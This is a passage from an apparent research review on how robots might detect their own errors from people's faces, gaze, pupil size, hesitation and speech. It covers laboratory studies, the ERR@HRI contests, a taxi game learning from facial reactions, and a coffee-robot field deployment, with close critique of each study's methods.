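The researchers knew of no earlier use of social signals to detect errors in real time in an interactive robot. However, *VITA* (2023) describes a robotic well-being coach with a built-in detector that checked 10 seconds of audio and video at a time for awkwardness or reactions to the robot's mistakes. The detector used signals from the face and voice but not the body, which had not helped in earlier work.

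### Viewers and repeated mistakes

Bystanders could also provide feedback if their faces change when they see a robot fail. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people ten short videos of robot failures, ten of human failures and ten of uneventful scenes. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below, while an ordinary camera filmed them from the front. The researchers analysed data from 25 participants.

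The best detector using the neckband was right 65.8% of the time on people it had not been trained on, compared with 60.6% for the best one using OpenFace on the front camera. About 58% of the frames came from uneventful scenes, so always answering "no failure" would have been almost as accurate as the best front-camera detector. Networks that classified raw images, without first measuring facial movements, did worse than that.

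Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained a separate neckband detector for each person on just 5% of that person's data. This suggests that people react differently and that a short calibration could help a great deal. But the researchers drew the 5% at random from the same recordings they used for testing, which makes the test easier, as it did for the EEG decoders. Each detector may partly have recognised how the person sat or held their head during a particular video.

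Models trained on individual participants also scored well on repeated robot errors. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu and Parreira, 2025), the best model detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people, and the best model for telling successive errors apart reached 84.1%.

Liu and Parreira cite earlier work in which people reacted more strongly as a robot kept failing. They first looked confused and changed how they spoke, and later raised their eyebrows, pursed their lips and sounded impatient. Surprise should have weakened as people came to expect failure, so the stronger reactions suggest frustration instead. Someone who has watched a robot drop ten cups may therefore show a weak brain response to the eleventh drop but still scowl clearly. The scowl would help the robot recognise that it is still failing, but would be poor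 evidence that the person had expected it to succeed.

### The ERR@HRI contests

Individual studies are difficult to compare because each uses its own robot, task and scoring method. In the ERR@HRI contests, teams tested their detectors on the same recordings, all of people who were not in the training data.

The *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* used 700 minutes of sessions between 23 employees and a robotic well-being coach. The organisers' baseline detectors were recurrent networks that used the face, voice and posture:

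| Target | Share of test time | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Baseline balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mistakes | 17% | 71% | 83% | 54% |
| User awkwardness | 23% | 73% | 77% | 57% |
| Either of these | 34% | 68% | 66% | 50% |

Three teams submitted results. The winning entry, described in *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, was an ensemble of MiniRocket classifiers, a fast type of classifier for signals over time. It applies a sliding window to speech, posture and facial features, so it could also run live.

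In the 2025 contest, Cao and colleagues also scored their baselines as if they were running live. For errors judged against the system's design, the baseline caught 39.5% of errors and raised 163 false alarms, with an F1 score of 0.24. These figures are consistent with it catching 34 of 86 errors, with about one alarm in six correct. If the 20 test sessions were of average length, it raised a false alarm almost every minute. For errors judged from the user's perspective, it caught 29% and raised 97 false alarms, with an F1 score of 0.13. Two teams beat the baselines on both tasks.

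The viewers in the 2026 contest filmed themselves at home with their own webcams, so lighting, distance and camera angle varied. The organisers' baseline network used the raw video instead of measured facial movements to detect whether someone was watching a failure. It had an F1 score of 0.89 for failures but only 0.11 for uneventful videos, because it almost always predicted "failure". Only six of the 46 videos that viewers could see were uneventful, so the network had few examples of viewers with nothing to react to.

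The organisers' papers report the baseline scores for all three contests but not the winning scores. Several baselines were close to chance, so a team could beat them with a detector still too unreliable for a robot to act on.

### Mistakes that people notice but do not show

Janssens and colleagues tested whether a camera can detect the robot mistakes that users notice. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with the robot Furhat. They thought they were testing six different systems, but the conversations followed scripts in which the robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each of the robot's utterances, participants pressed a button to indicate whether the utterance had been a mistake or inappropriate. They marked 27.2% of about 2,600 short exchanges as mistakes.

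The detector picked the three moments in each exchange when the face moved most, and analysed about a second around each. The researchers tried both general image-recognition networks and software made for faces, along with several ways of dividing and shortening the clips. None of these detectors did better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.48.

The test set held about a tenth of the exchanges, probably from around four people. With a sample of that size, an AUC of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0.40 to 0.56, or a wider range if those few people were unusual. These faces may therefore contain a weak signal, but a strong one that this method can read is unlikely.

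To find out whether the detector was at fault, the researchers asked 17 people to watch 20 of the exchanges without sound and judge whether each contained a mistake. Six did, according to the user. The judges were right 56% of the time on average, with individual scores from 35% to 70%. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. Judges recognised mistakes half of the time and agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Six mistakes is a small sample, but these results suggest that the detector was not missing signs that were obvious to people.

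Before asking the judges, the researchers trained the same type of network on 139 short clips from Tenor, an online collection of animated images, in which people looked either plainly confused or neutral. The network's accuracy of 69.7% was no better than always answering "confused", because 70% of the clips showed confusion, but it generally gave confused faces higher scores than neutral ones (AUC 0.78). Fewer than 30 clips were available for testing, so both figures are approximate.

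This test does not rule out faults in other parts of the detector. The Tenor clips lasted four seconds at most, so the network could use the whole clip. In the conversations, a program first had to choose which moments to analyse. In a separate check, it found only 30 of the 49 moments that people had marked as important, so some expressions may never have reached the network. However, the human judges saw the complete exchanges and did little better than the detector.

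### Why the results differ

The published AUC values cover a wide range:

| Recording | What counted as a positive case | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People building with LEGO (Trung and colleagues) | An error the robot was programmed to make | Up to 0.66 |
| Conversations (Cao and colleagues) | The robot departed from its design | 0.59 |
| Conversations (Cao and colleagues) | The user interrupted to correct the robot | 0.70 |
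| Conversations about recipes (Janssens and colleagues) | The user pressed a button to mark a mistake | 0.48 |
| Clips from Tenor (Janssens and colleagues) | A plainly confused face | 0.78 |

One possible explanation is that physical mistakes are easier to detect than mistakes in conversation. When a robot arm drops something, everyone can see it at the same moment, whereas a listener may need several seconds to decide that a comment was irrelevant. People may also hide their irritation in conversation out of politeness. Trung and colleagues' detector did work better for technical failures than for breaches of social norms. But physical failures do not guarantee a clear reaction. In the neckband study, people watched robots fall over and a person crash a lawnmower, and the front camera did only slightly better than always giving the same answer. Kontogiorgos and colleagues, meanwhile, had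 some success with conversations.

The choice of label probably matters more. Cao and colleagues counted an error each time a user interrupted to correct the robot, so every positive case included a visible or audible reaction by definition. Their detector also had access to the user's voice, which makes an interruption much easier to detect. Both facts help explain why the AUC was higher for these errors than for departures from the robot's design, some of which produced no reaction at all. Labels based on visible reactions raise a detector's measured performance partly because they leave out people who noticed a mistake but showed no reaction.

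Labels based on button presses include those people. They should also be cleaner than labels based on scripted errors, because they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. In the study by Janssens and colleagues, the participants had noticed the mistakes and their faces still gave no usable sign, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from faces.

But the button may have caused some of the problem. Someone who can report a mistake by pressing a button has less need to frown, and Furhat never responded to frowns anyway. Janssens and colleagues raise both possibilities, and add that participants probably expected mistakes, which had no consequences for them. Participants who expected mistakes may have judged a comment wrong without being surprised by it. An experiment could test the effect of the button by having half the participants press it during the conversation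 and the other half mark mistakes afterwards while watching a recording. Scoring the existing videos against the scripted errors would show how much the choice of label matters.

Facial and bodily signals can sometimes predict people's own judgements. *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild* (2025) used people's faces, head movements and distance from the robot to classify their satisfaction ratings, with accuracies of up to 93.4%. But there were only 46 interactions, 31 with medium or high ratings, and the researchers chose ten features from hundreds of candidates. Each rating also covered a whole interaction. A dissatisfied person can move away or look elsewhere for minutes, which is much easier to detect than a brief response to one sentence.

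Differences in expressiveness probably account for much of the gap between the conversations and the Tenor clips. The researchers selected clips in which a face clearly showed confusion or nothing in particular. Experiment participants vary in expressiveness, and the surprise experiments found that many do not show what they feel. A detector trained on expressive people would miss most of the mistakes that restrained people notice, and a robot that treated a calm face as approval would learn mainly from the most expressive people. Calibrating for each person may help when someone's reaction is subtle but consistent, but it cannot help if their face does not change.

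Context may be as important as the face. The human judges had no sound, so they could not hear what the robot had just said. The robot arm that asked questions used remarks, its own recent movements and people's answers as well as their faces. Its success therefore does not contradict the negative result. It used a facial expression as a reason to ask, then relied on the person's answer to determine whether there had been an error.

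### Learning from faces

Researchers have also tried to use facial expressions as reward signals for a learning machine. Several earlier systems relied on people to teach with their expressions, or treated a smile as approval. Cui and colleagues wanted to use reactions that people produce anyway, so they told participants only that the study was recording their reactions for research, not that a machine might learn from them.

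Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants received poker chips based on its earnings and later exchanged them for a gift card, so they had a reason to care what it did. The taxi usually headed for one kind of object but sometimes changed course on the way. Cui and colleagues added these changes to violate people's expectations, hoping to provoke more reactions.

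The researchers first tested whether people could infer the objects' values from recordings of participants' faces. Six of the researchers watched the recordings alongside a disguised version of the game, in which coloured shapes replaced the objects, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. Each ranking was scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. Three objects make three pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the correct order gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The six researchers averaged 0.21, and only the best of them, with 0.57, scored clearly better than chance.

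Smiles were common but, contrary to the usual assumptions, had no strong link with gains or losses. Nods were more common after gains and frowns after losses, and both typically started about a second and a half after the event. Reactions to losing 1 dollar looked much like reactions to losing 5, so a face could help show whether an event was good or bad but gave little information about how bad it was.

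Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network on facial action units and head movements. For each event, it estimated the probability that the taxi had just earned 6, lost 1 or lost 5. Its inputs did not include the state of the game, so the researchers could apply it to other tasks. The best version used only facial movements from the event onwards.

A learning program can combine these estimates using Bayes' rule. There are six ways to assign the three values to three objects, A, B and C. Suppose the program considers them equally likely at first. The taxi hits A, and from the person's face the network gives a 50% probability to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. The taxi then hits B, and the probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%. The program multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's estimate for the object the taxi hit, and rescales the results:

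| Values of A, B and C | At the start | After hitting A | After hitting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, −1, −5 | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| +6, −5, −1 | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| −1, +6, −5 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| −1, −5, +6 | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| −5, +6, −1 | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| −5, −1, +6 | 17% | 10% | 8% |

After two ambiguous reactions, the program rates one possibility as the most likely without ruling out the others. It would now steer towards A and avoid B. Further reactions would either strengthen or correct this estimate. As with EEG, this works only if the network's mistakes are not all in the same direction.

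The network's rankings were significantly better than chance on new recordings of people who were already in its training data. Ten new people then each watched one session in which a taxi learned from their faces in real time. The taxi earned more than one that moved at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up assigning the highest probability to values that led to the best behaviour. Guessing would achieve this second result about a third of the time if ranking the passenger first were enough. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The taxi could already plan a route to any object, so it only had to learn which objects people wanted it to reach.

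They also tested the network on a real robot arm that sorted objects into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight prepared movements, in which the arm recycled a can, recycled the wrong object or put nothing in the bin. The network scored how positive each person's face looked over the whole movement. The scores, averaged across people, ranked the eight movements fairly similarly to their true values (τ = 0.70). A robot with only one user could not average scores this way.

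These results came from favourable conditions. Participants had money at stake and nothing else to look at, and most were computer science students. People who know that a robot learns from their faces may also start to exaggerate their expressions, and the feedback would then no longer be implicit. The error detectors described earlier use a facial reaction at most to trigger an alarm or a question, not to train the robot's policy.

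The taxi also learned what people wanted, which can differ from what they expected. Its network learned to predict gains and losses, so a surprising gain and a predictable one had the same label. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model how people's expectations change, although these changes probably affect people's reactions. Someone who has given up on a bad taxi may look delighted when it finds a passenger and barely react when it hits another parked car. A program that ignored this change could misclassify the person's resignation as approval.

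## Gaze, pupil size and hesitation

Gaze can help a robot work out which of its actions or parts broke a person's expectation, because people usually look at whatever they are trying to understand. A frown rarely shows what caused it. Pupil size and hesitation also give less detail than gaze. Pupils widen with surprise, but also with mental effort and in dim light, and a person may pause because the robot surprised them or because they are thinking.

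### Where people look when a robot goes wrong

In *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2018) tracked the gaze of 24 people as they used a joystick to make a robot arm spear pieces of food on a plate. The amount of automatic help ranged from none to an arm that did everything once the person had chosen a piece. In ordinary operation, people looked only at the tip of the tool or at the food they wanted.

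Two kinds of trouble changed this pattern. Sometimes the arm's elbow got in the way as the person tried to lower the tool, and the person looked at the elbow, which people otherwise almost never did. At other times the robot blocked the view, and people moved their heads sideways to see past it. Each happened at least five times in the recordings. A glance at the elbow is more useful than a simple alarm because the robot could respond by moving that joint while keeping the tool in place. But the person had steered the arm into the awkward position, so the glance may reflect a gap in their mental model of how the arm bends rather than a mistake by the robot.

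Aronson and Admoni propose that a robot learn what normal gaze looks like during a task and treat any departure as a sign that something unexpected has happened. The robot would then not need examples of every possible fault. The detector was still a proposal in *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation* (2020). A person's gaze may also depart from normal for reasons unrelated to the robot. Aronson and Admoni give the example of a friend in the hallway interrupting the person's work.

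*Analysing eye gaze patterns during confusion and errors in human–agent collaborations* (Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2022) compared people's gaze when they were working normally with an artificial agent, when the agent made an error and when they were confused about the task. People looked more at the agent when it made an error and more at their surroundings when they were confused. An agent could use this difference to decide whether to explain its own behaviour or help with the task.

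In a later study, *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* (2025), the same group tried to make that decision automatically while people cooked with an agent in a virtual kitchen. The best classifier was an ensemble of MiniRocket classifiers, the type that won the 2024 face-reading contest. It worked best when it updated its predictions often, using 3 to 5 seconds of data each time. Wachowiak and colleagues trained it to recognise confusion and agent errors, which they treated as the moments that call for an explanation, though people may not want one every time.

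### A robot that pauses or misplaces a piece

In *Gazing at Failure* (2025), Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal had 27 people solve tangram puzzles with a robot and recorded usable gaze data from 26 of them. In each puzzle, the robot placed four pieces and the person placed three. The robot failed on one of its pieces. It either stopped for 15 seconds while holding the piece, or put it in the wrong place, waited 5 seconds and then moved it to the correct one.

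During the long pause, people spent a larger share of their time looking at the robot's face and torso than in normal turns. When the robot misplaced a piece, the share of time they spent looking at each area did not differ significantly from normal turns, but their gaze moved between areas in a more predictable order. People also made more gaze shifts during both kinds of failure, but this result is harder to interpret because the failures made the robot's turn 15 to 16.5 seconds longer and the researchers counted shifts over the whole turn.

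People seem to look where they expect a piece to go, whether or not the robot is about to put it there. While the robot was misplacing a piece, people looked at the spot where the piece belonged for 41% of the time they spent looking at the puzzle. The mistake was not the main reason, since the share over whole puzzles ranged from 47% in the first to 22% in the fourth. A robot could therefore use people's gaze to learn what they expect before it acts, and compare that with its own plan.

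The decline over the four puzzles is a problem for this idea, because a robot would get less information from a partner who has grown used to it. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people became less engaged. But everyone solved the puzzles in the same order, so the shapes may explain part of the decline.

In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (2025), the same researchers trained classifiers on these recordings. When the classifiers were given the time a failure began, they needed only 5 seconds of gaze to recognise pauses with about 90% accuracy and misplaced pieces with about 80%. Each person contributed 12 normal turns and 2 failures of each kind. If the test data kept that mix, a program that always answered "no failure" would be right 86% of the time for either kind of failure, but it would miss every failure. The classifiers caught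 about 94% of the pauses and 90% of the misplacements.

However, the normal and failure samples covered different parts of the task. A normal sample ran from the start of the pickup to the placement, while a failure sample covered only the pause, or only the movement to the wrong place and the wait there. A classifier could therefore have distinguished them partly by which stage of the movement the person was watching.

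When the researchers did not give the classifiers the time of the failure and instead ran them on the gaze data every second, as a robot in use would have to, the most accurate one was right only about 60% of the time. Another type detected more failures, but its overall accuracy was below 50%, so it must have raised many false alarms.

Ordinary cameras are more convenient than the eye-tracking glasses worn in the tangram study, but they can fail for some users. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) describes a system that tracked people's gaze to determine when to turn to the next page of a task. For 4 of the 17 people analysed, gaze triggered fewer than half of the page turns. Reflections from sunlight and spectacles caused tracking errors, and three people rarely looked back at the robot's face.

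### The wrong cup

Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup, and the robot picks up a white one although there is a blue one beside it. An EEG decoder classifies the person's response as surprise. The person may have expected the blue cup, or expected the white one but thought the robot would hold it by the handle. The decoder could also be wrong.

Before the alarm, the robot assigns these explanations probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. If the decoder's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the alarm changes them to 43%, 43% and 14%. As in the blocked corridor example, the alarm cannot distinguish between two beliefs that make surprise equally likely.

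The robot then checks where the person mainly looks over the next two seconds. Suppose the chances are as follows:

| What the person expected | Looks at the blue cup | Looks at the robot's gripper | Looks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue cup | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| A different grip | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| What the robot did | 5% | 55% | 40% |

Multiplying these chances by the probabilities after the alarm, and rescaling, gives:

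| Evidence | Expected the blue cup | Expected a different grip | Not surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Alarm, then a look at the blue cup | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Alarm, then a look at the gripper | 18% | 65% | 17% |

If the person looks at the blue cup, it makes sense for the robot to offer it, whereas a look at the gripper suggests that the robot should change or explain its grip. If the person looks elsewhere, the first two explanations remain equally likely. A glance at the blue cup also does not show why the person expected it. They may think the white cup is dirty or belongs to someone else, and the robot would have to ask to find out.

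The 60% in this example is invented, but gaze can be fairly informative about what people want. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework* (2022) reports that Huang and colleagues built a program that predicted, from gaze alone and with 76% accuracy, which item a person was about to request. A robot that used such predictions reached for objects 2.5 seconds earlier than one that waited for the request. With the same information, the robot in the example might have taken the blue cup from the start.

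### Pupil size

Sound is a good way to test whether surprise widens the pupil, because it does not change the light reaching the eye. In *Pupillary dilation response reflects surprising moments in music*, listeners' pupils widened at surprising moments whether they were rating their surprise or only listening. In 2011, Preuschoff and colleagues used a gambling game played with sounds and found that the pupil responded to surprise rather than to the reward people expected.

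Even in steady light, pupils can widen for reasons other than surprise. *Pupil dilation signals uncertainty and surprise in a learning gambling task* (Lavín, San Martín and Rosales Jubal, 2014) linked dilation to uncertainty as well. *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome* cites further work linking dilation to people's awareness of their own errors and to uncertainty about what to do. A person's pupils might therefore widen before a robot acts, because the person is unsure what it will do.

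The pupil response is also slow. In *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, people saw pairs of images in which the first usually predicted the second. When they attended to the images, their pupils were larger after an unexpected second image. The difference began after about 0.6 seconds and was significant between 1.5 and 2.8 seconds. A robot that acts twice a second would have taken three more actions by the start of that period and five by the end.

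Pupil responses may still provide information about beliefs. *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* found that, after children made explicit predictions, their pupil responses correlated with a calculated measure of how much the outcome changed their beliefs. The paper also warns against treating dilation as proof that someone felt surprised, and suggests also asking them whether they did.

None of these experiments involved a robot, and light is easier to control on a screen. Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, asked 30 people to judge 154 captions they believed an AI system had written. Half of the captions contained one wrong word. The researchers kept the room lighting steady and the screen 60 centimetres away. Each photograph appeared with the correct caption for one group and the wrong one for the other, so its brightness could not indicate whether the caption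 was wrong.

Even under these conditions, no pupil measure differed significantly between agreement and disagreement across all participants. Some did for individual participants, but only 7 of the 30 had any significant gaze or pupil measures. The wrong words may have been too minor to provoke much response.

The light reaching the eye changes when a person looks from a white table to a robot's dark arm, or when the arm casts a shadow. Gaze and pupil size would then change together for a reason unrelated to surprise. A convincing test would need the same movement in the same light, expected in some trials and unexpected in others, as with NAO's head turns. It would also need to keep mental effort equal, because someone working out an unfamiliar movement may be thinking harder as well as feeling surprised.

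### Hesitation

Moon and colleagues have studied hesitation gestures that robots perform for people to see. When a person hesitates, the robot must interpret the hesitation. The person may pause, slow down or hold back a command, and each of these can have several causes.

*RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to a failing medical robot, cites Bremers and colleagues' review for the claim that signs of hesitation can help distinguish failed interactions from successful ones. It adds that many of the studies are small and specific to one setting. Even if hesitation is linked to failure, that would not show that it reflects surprise, since people may also slow down because a failed task has become harder.

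People sometimes wait to give a command even when they suspect an error. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), a robot's artificial eyes showed a reflection of what it was looking at, so people could anticipate what it would do. Some participants seemed to notice early that the robot was about to pick up the wrong object, but they typically waited for the arm to move before interrupting. They may have been checking their suspicion or being polite.

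Decision time can also be ambiguous. In the caption experiment, the time people spent looking before they answered differed significantly between agreement and disagreement. People may have hesitated because a caption contradicted what they saw, but checking ten words against a photograph also takes time. Their recorded answers were good labels for disagreement, but not for surprise.

Similar problems arise when people work with robots. Aronson and Admoni's joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so users had to press a button to reach the others. A pause in steering might only mean that the user was looking for the right setting. In the tangram study, some people were so focused on their own next piece that they missed the robot's movements. Reaction speed may also depend on how serious an error is. Bremers and colleagues describe an experiment by Stiber and Huang in which people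 reacted faster to more severe errors.

These observations are weak evidence that hesitation reflects surprise rather than difficulty or caution. A handover experiment could test this more directly. Each person would say which of two tools they expected, and the robot would then offer one of them, using the same movement each time. The tools would have the same weight and handle, so if people reached more slowly for the unexpected one, difficulty in grasping it could not be the reason. Repeating the test with a faster arm would show how much caution alone slows people down.

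### Combining signals

A second signal helps only if it adds information that the first one lacks. Selim and colleagues combined gaze, including pupil size, with facial movements to predict whether a person disagreed with a caption. They trained one set of decoders on some participants and tested it on others, and also trained separate decoders for each person:

| Signal | Balanced accuracy, new people | Balanced accuracy, separate decoders |
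|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| Face | 49.9% | 51.8% |
| Both | 51.8% | 54.0% |

Gaze alone did better than gaze combined with facial data in both tests. Most people's faces stayed neutral, so the facial data probably added mainly noise. A robot that drops something might provoke clearer expressions than a wrong word in a caption, and the combination might then work better.

Selim and colleagues later raised the average for gaze to 68.4% by choosing the best of nine settings for each person. Using any single setting for everyone gave between 61.6% and 63.1%. With about 136 judgements per person, picking the highest-scoring of nine equally good settings could raise the result by up to about six points by chance, so the higher figure needs a test on new data.

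Other combinations have produced more encouraging results. Wachowiak and colleagues found that gaze was crucial to the classifier's accuracy for the agent in the virtual kitchen, and that information about the task also helped, but less. Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, report that joystick movements predict a user's goal less well when the controls are restricted, and that gaze can then supply some of the missing information. Their program predicted what the user wanted to reach and did not detect whether the robot had surprised the user.

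Adding EEG to other data can also make some predictions worse. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured the effect on each prediction separately:

gain = (p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)²

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of an event without EEG, p₂ is the probability with EEG, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot has made an error and the existing system puts the probability of an error at 70%. If adding EEG raises this to 90%, the gain is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If it lowers it to 40%, the gain is 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, so one misleading recording can cancel the gain from three good ones.

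Yu and colleagues trained a program to estimate this gain in advance, so that a robot could use EEG only when it was likely to help. Across three datasets, the program distinguished cases where EEG helped from cases where it did not, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84. They also ran a control that the simulations with replayed EEG lacked, replacing each EEG recording with one from a different moment. Predictions were better with the correctly matched recordings, which is evidence that the EEG carried information specific to the moment. However, they tested adding EEG to an existing predictor, so the results do not show how much EEG would add to gaze.

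Gaze and EEG are also less independent than they appear, because EEG picks up the voltage from eye movements. In the cup example, the person's eye movement could have set off the EEG alarm, and 84% would then be too high.

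## Reactions to robots in public places

Participants in a laboratory usually sit where the cameras can see them and have little to look at except the robot. In a hallway, people can talk to friends, check their phones or leave. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Maia Stiber and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university building for about three weeks, six hours a day, to find out whether people in this setting still react visibly to a robot's mistakes.

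Customers ordered on a touch screen and then watched a robot arm insert a capsule, place a cup, press the button and deliver the coffee. Researchers came by only to restock it, when no participants were there. The robot sometimes made one of four planned errors, such as leaving out the capsule, and then corrected it so that customers got their drink. It also made unplanned errors, which it could not correct by itself. Forty-nine people took part in 39 complete interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. Twenty-five of the interactions contained a total of 43 errors. Two coders used the recordings to mark when each error began and how people reacted.

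### Nineteen seconds to react

People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors (97.67%). The first reaction came an average of 18.81 seconds after the error and lasted about 9 seconds. The standard deviation of the delay was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, which suggests that most reactions came fairly soon and a few came very late. For example, 39 reactions after 9 seconds and three after two and a half minutes would give almost the same average and standard deviation.

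The interval runs from the first moment when the coder judged that a customer could have recognised the error to the first visible or audible sign of a reaction. It includes any time the customer spent looking elsewhere, wondering whether something was wrong or hiding a reaction. A customer's brain may have responded long before their face did, so the 19 seconds cannot be compared with the half-second in which an ErrP appears.

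Some of the errors also had no obvious start. A robot that fails to press a button looks at first like one about to press it. When the robot brewed without a capsule, it produced hot water, which a customer might not notice until the cup arrived. Stiber and colleagues expect more attentive customers to react sooner, but they do not report delays separately for attentive and distracted customers or for different errors.

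Because the delay varies so much, a robot could not reliably identify which action caused a reaction, but it could respond by checking everything it had done since the order.

The 97.67% figure is also not a detector's sensitivity, because the coders knew that an error had occurred and could wait as long as necessary for a sign of a reaction. They did not repeat the procedure from random uneventful moments, which would have shown how often people appear to react when nothing has happened. Groups spoke an average of 68.6 sentences per interaction, or roughly one every five seconds if their visits were of average length, so someone would have spoken soon after almost any event.

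### Which reactions set errors apart

The coders noted which behaviours people showed in response to errors and which they showed at other times:

| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
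| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |

The two columns have different denominators. An interaction counted in the right-hand column if the person smiled even once outside an error, and interactions lasted more than five minutes on average. To count in the left-hand column, a smile had to be part of the reaction to a particular error. So people may well have smiled more often after errors, even though the figures for smiling are similar. Still, a robot that treated every smile as a sign of an error would have raised at least one false alarm in 62% of the interactions.

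The results for grimaces and shocked expressions are more convincing because people had far more time to make these faces outside errors. People grimaced at about nine errors and never outside them. They looked shocked at about ten errors and otherwise in only one interaction. Still, dividing 23 by 3 does not show that a shocked face makes an error eight times as likely. The coders may also have been more likely to see a grimace when they knew that the robot had just dropped something.

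Even a perfect detector of these two expressions would have caught only 10 to 19 of the 43 errors, depending on how often the two expressions occurred together. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people often feel surprise without showing it on their faces.

Physical help was the most common of the behaviours that occurred only after errors, and it can reveal more than a facial expression. Someone who puts a cup under the machine shows which step they think the robot has missed. The robot paused when it detected a hand in its working area, but it could not recognise what a customer had done to help. Some customers helped in the wrong way and caused further errors without realising it, so their actions were better evidence of what they believed than of what the robot needed.

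### When an expected error does not happen

Some customers treated correct actions as errors. The robot pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, and it was designed to grip cups tightly so it would not drop them and to take two at a time so that a full cup would not be too hot to hold. If the robot learned to avoid whatever people reacted to, it might start using single cups and burn people's fingers.

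People also reacted when the robot stopped making a mistake. Of the seven participants who came back for further visits, three reacted when an error they had seen before did not happen again. One said that it had worked this time, and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. Within single visits, when the robot made an error with the first coffee but not the second, customers also reacted at the step where it had gone wrong before.

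The robot had not failed, so these reactions are difficult to explain as reports of failure. They make sense if the customers had come to expect the error and reacted when it did not happen. Pleasure at getting the coffee may have contributed, but the timing suggests that people were watching for that particular step. A robot programmed to treat every reaction as a complaint would have recorded this improvement as an error.

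With only seven people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Some of the seven may never have had the chance to react this way, since they first had to see an error and then see the robot avoid it.

Expectation does not explain every reaction. In the 13 interactions with more than one error, customers had good reason to expect further trouble, and one was waiting for the robot to drop something. Yet many responded more strongly. Customers stepped in to help in nine of these interactions, spoke negatively in seven and lost interest in six. As with repeated errors in the laboratory, frustration probably mattered more than surprise, and some people may have helped just to get their coffee.

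A single error could also cause several reactions. In one case, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, made the motion of putting it in the machine, closed the lid and brewed plain water. The robot did not immediately recover from 22 of the errors, and 14 of these caused at least one more reaction as the consequences unfolded. The later reactions were often more explicit, and some customers started to work out the cause aloud. A robot that counted each reaction as a new error would overestimate its mistakes, but it could learn more about what went wrong from the later remarks than from a first reaction such as "oh no".

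All this evidence about mental models is indirect, because nobody recorded what customers expected before the robot acted. Stiber and colleagues define a robot error as a mismatch between the user's mental model and the robot's actions, so their conclusion that reactions to errors reveal such mismatches is partly true by definition. They emailed customers a survey after each order, but few replied. If someone laughed when the robot took two cups, we can't tell from the video whether they had expected one cup or had no expectation and found the movement funny. The researchers could have used the ordering screen to ask customers what they thought the robot would do first, although the question might have changed how closely customers watched.

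The participants all came from one building and had chosen to enter a marked recording area. The analysis left out at least eight visits in which people approached the robot but did not order. If the robot confused or annoyed any of those people, their reactions are missing from the results.

### Groups, phones and return visits

Groups gave the robot far more speech to interpret than people on their own, who spoke an average of about three sentences per visit. Per minute, groups offered about 14 times as much extra information about the robot or the task, but 42 times as much irrelevant talk. They made informative comments on 96% of the errors they saw.

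People in a group also react to each other. If one person laughs at the robot and two friends laugh because the first one did, the robot has one piece of evidence, not three. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several members share. That could help filter out individual distractions, but a joke can make everyone laugh at once. Working out who reacted first, and what that person was looking at, might be more reliable.

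Phones caused two problems. In 38% of the interactions, people used their phones at some point when no error was happening, so they might not have been watching the robot. In 44%, people recorded the robot, so they were watching closely, but their phones may have hidden their faces from the robot's cameras.

Much of this behaviour was probably due to novelty. Five of the seven returning participants stopped recording the robot, and three paid less attention to it, for example by walking away while it worked. New customers also have less accurate mental models, so more of what the robot does can surprise them. Reaction rates from first visits may therefore overestimate how often people would react to a robot they use every morning. The deployment was too short, and too few people returned, to measure the decline.

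### A coaching robot at work

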